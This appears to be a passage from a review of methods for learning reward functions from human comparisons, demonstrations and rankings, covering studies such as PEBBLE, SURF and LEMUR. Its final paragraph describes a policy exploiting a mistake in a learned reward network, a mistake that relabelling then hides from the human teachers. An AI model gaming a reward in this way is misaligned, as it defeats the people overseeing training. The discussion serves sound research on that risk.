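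Knowing Alice's favourite flight on the first list doesn't reveal what she thinks of overnight flights, so the program has her choose between two reward functions. One scores an $8 daytime flight highest, and the other a $6 overnight flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the first reward function shows she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

The method assumes that a person chooses a reward function with probability proportional to exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour it produces), where β measures how consistent the person is. Since only the behaviour matters, the true reward can belong to a larger class than the reward functions offered. In one test with 20 features, the program offered only linear rewards but learned a true reward that included squares and products, and it did well in new environments. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear,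 it became confident and performed badly.

This is a promising way to combine readable queries with an expressive reward, but it was tested on an easier version of the problem. With 20 features, a reward with all terms up to degree two has 230 weights, and learning them to a precision of 0.1 takes about 760 bits. The program needed only 20 bits because it chose from a fixed list of one million candidates that included the true reward. Simulated people answered all the queries.

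In some queries, the person also set a feature's weight, as if with a slider. The slider had nine positions in the simulations, so one answer could provide up to 3.2 bits. Real designers may find it hard to choose a weight accurately, which Mindermann and colleagues did not test.

### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration can provide far more information than a comparison. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to set the starting distribution and then refine it with comparisons. Their reward is linear, and they choose the comparisons by volume removal. The starting probability of a weight vector w is proportional to

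exp(β·w·(sum of the demonstrations' features))

In simulation, the program learned as much from one demonstration and ten comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a moon lander and 20 on a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

More demonstrations did not always help. On the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, though still faster than with none. The formula treats demonstrations as independent evidence, so if all three share a flaw, the flaw is counted three times. The starting distribution is then narrower around the wrong weights, and the comparisons have to correct it.

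Fifteen people then taught a physical robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They gave five demonstrations with one method, and one demonstration plus answers to 15 comparisons with the other. They preferred the second method and thought the robot did the task better with it. The study didn't test comparisons alone, so it doesn't measure how many queries a real person's demonstration saves. Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each query.

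A demonstration can also be one of the options in a query. In Iterated Correction, the person ranks the demonstration together with two new trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next query. On the moon lander, ten of these queries were as useful as about 20 ordinary ones when the first demonstration was poor, and about 15 when it was good. Keeping the best trajectory so far resembles the fast Gaussian process variant, except that here the person decides which trajectory is best.

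### Rankings

Ranking several options gives more information than picking the best one. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. The table shows the most information one answer can give.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1.0 |
| Choose the best of three | 3 | 1.6 |
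| Choose the best of five | 5 | 2.3 |
| Rank three | 6 | 2.6 |
| Rank five | 120 | 6.9 |

Palan and colleagues tested rankings on the driving task and the moon lander, again with a linear reward. The program learned as much from rankings of three trajectories as from choices of the best of five, as the table would suggest. It also learned clearly more from rankings than from single choices among the same number of options.

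Asking for a ranking reduces the number of queries but may not reduce the number of judgements, because sorting five options can take seven pairwise comparisons. Ranking mostly saves viewing time, since the person views five trajectories instead of the 14 shown in seven separate pairwise queries. This matters most for robots with long trajectories or devices that the user has to try on.

### Longer clips

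When a reward network scores single moments, a query usually compares two short clips, and a clip's reward is the sum of the scores of its steps. *PEBBLE* (2021), which Hejna and Sadigh used as their baseline, learned more from longer clips than from single steps when teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk.

The Bradley-Terry model suggests one reason why longer clips can make each answer more informative. Suppose two candidate rewards disagree about which clip is better, and each predicts an average gap of 0.1 per step. If the clips are one step long, the answer gives 0.0018 bits of information. If they are 50 steps long, the gap is 5 and the answer gives 0.94 bits. Longer clips also give the person more context. However, the answer doesn't reveal which steps the person liked, so clips can become too long if good and bad moments cancel out.

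Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, compared the effects of clip length and query selection. Their program learns from several teachers with conflicting wishes, such as one who wants a simulated running robot to go fast and another who wants it to save energy. It trains a separate neural network reward for each teacher, then a set of policies that balance the rewards in different ways.

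With 300 queries per teacher, the robot learned faster at first from clips of 1 and 35 steps, but its progress levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. When trained on 50-step clips, it overtook those runs and kept improving. In a separate test, the program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked about the ones with the most uncertain answers. This consistently beat random querying, but only by a small margin. Adikari and colleagues conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips the program shows.

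That conclusion comes from tests on one robot, with five runs per setting and answers from a program. The answers were free of noise, so the Bradley-Terry argument can't explain the result. The simple selection rule used only the uncertainty of the answer, and a better rule might have helped more. On the four-legged robot in *PEBBLE*, choosing uncertain queries was clearly better than choosing queries at random. Still, lengthening the clips is easy to try because it needs no estimate of uncertainty. When two of the researchers acted as teachers, each answered 200 queries about 50-step clips in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per query.

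### Reusing unlabelled experience

A robot in training produces far more behaviour than people can compare, but a program can also use the behaviour that no one compares. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark paper, explains that the robot moves at random at the start of training, so its clips make poor queries. *PEBBLE* therefore has the robot explore before the first query by rewarding it for doing something new.

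The second part of the method is *relabelling*. The robot stores its past experience and trains on it repeatedly, but the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward network. Whenever new answers change the network, *PEBBLE* recalculates the reward of every stored step. One answer can therefore change what the robot learns from everything it has done. With 1,400 queries on the four-legged robot, relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploring first improved it further.

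*SURF* (2022) builds on *PEBBLE* by also training the reward network on pairs of clips that nobody has compared and on altered copies of the clips that people did compare. Both additions aim to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, and neither restricts the reward class.

LEMUR combines exploration and relabelling with a store of experience that all its policies share. Adikari and colleagues tested it on the running robot with each part removed in turn. Performance fell most without the shared store and only modestly without relabelling. Without exploration, the robot learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. The standard setup used 3,900 queries per teacher, but 260 were enough to learn adequate policies.

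In LEMUR, every query comes from the initial exploration, so the teachers never compare clips of the policies that the program is training. This makes a varied pool easy to collect, but it removes the safeguard suggested by Tien and colleagues' example of the spinning robot arm. If a policy learns to exploit a mistake in the reward network, relabelling spreads the mistake to all the stored experience, and no later query will show the teachers the behaviour that reveals it.
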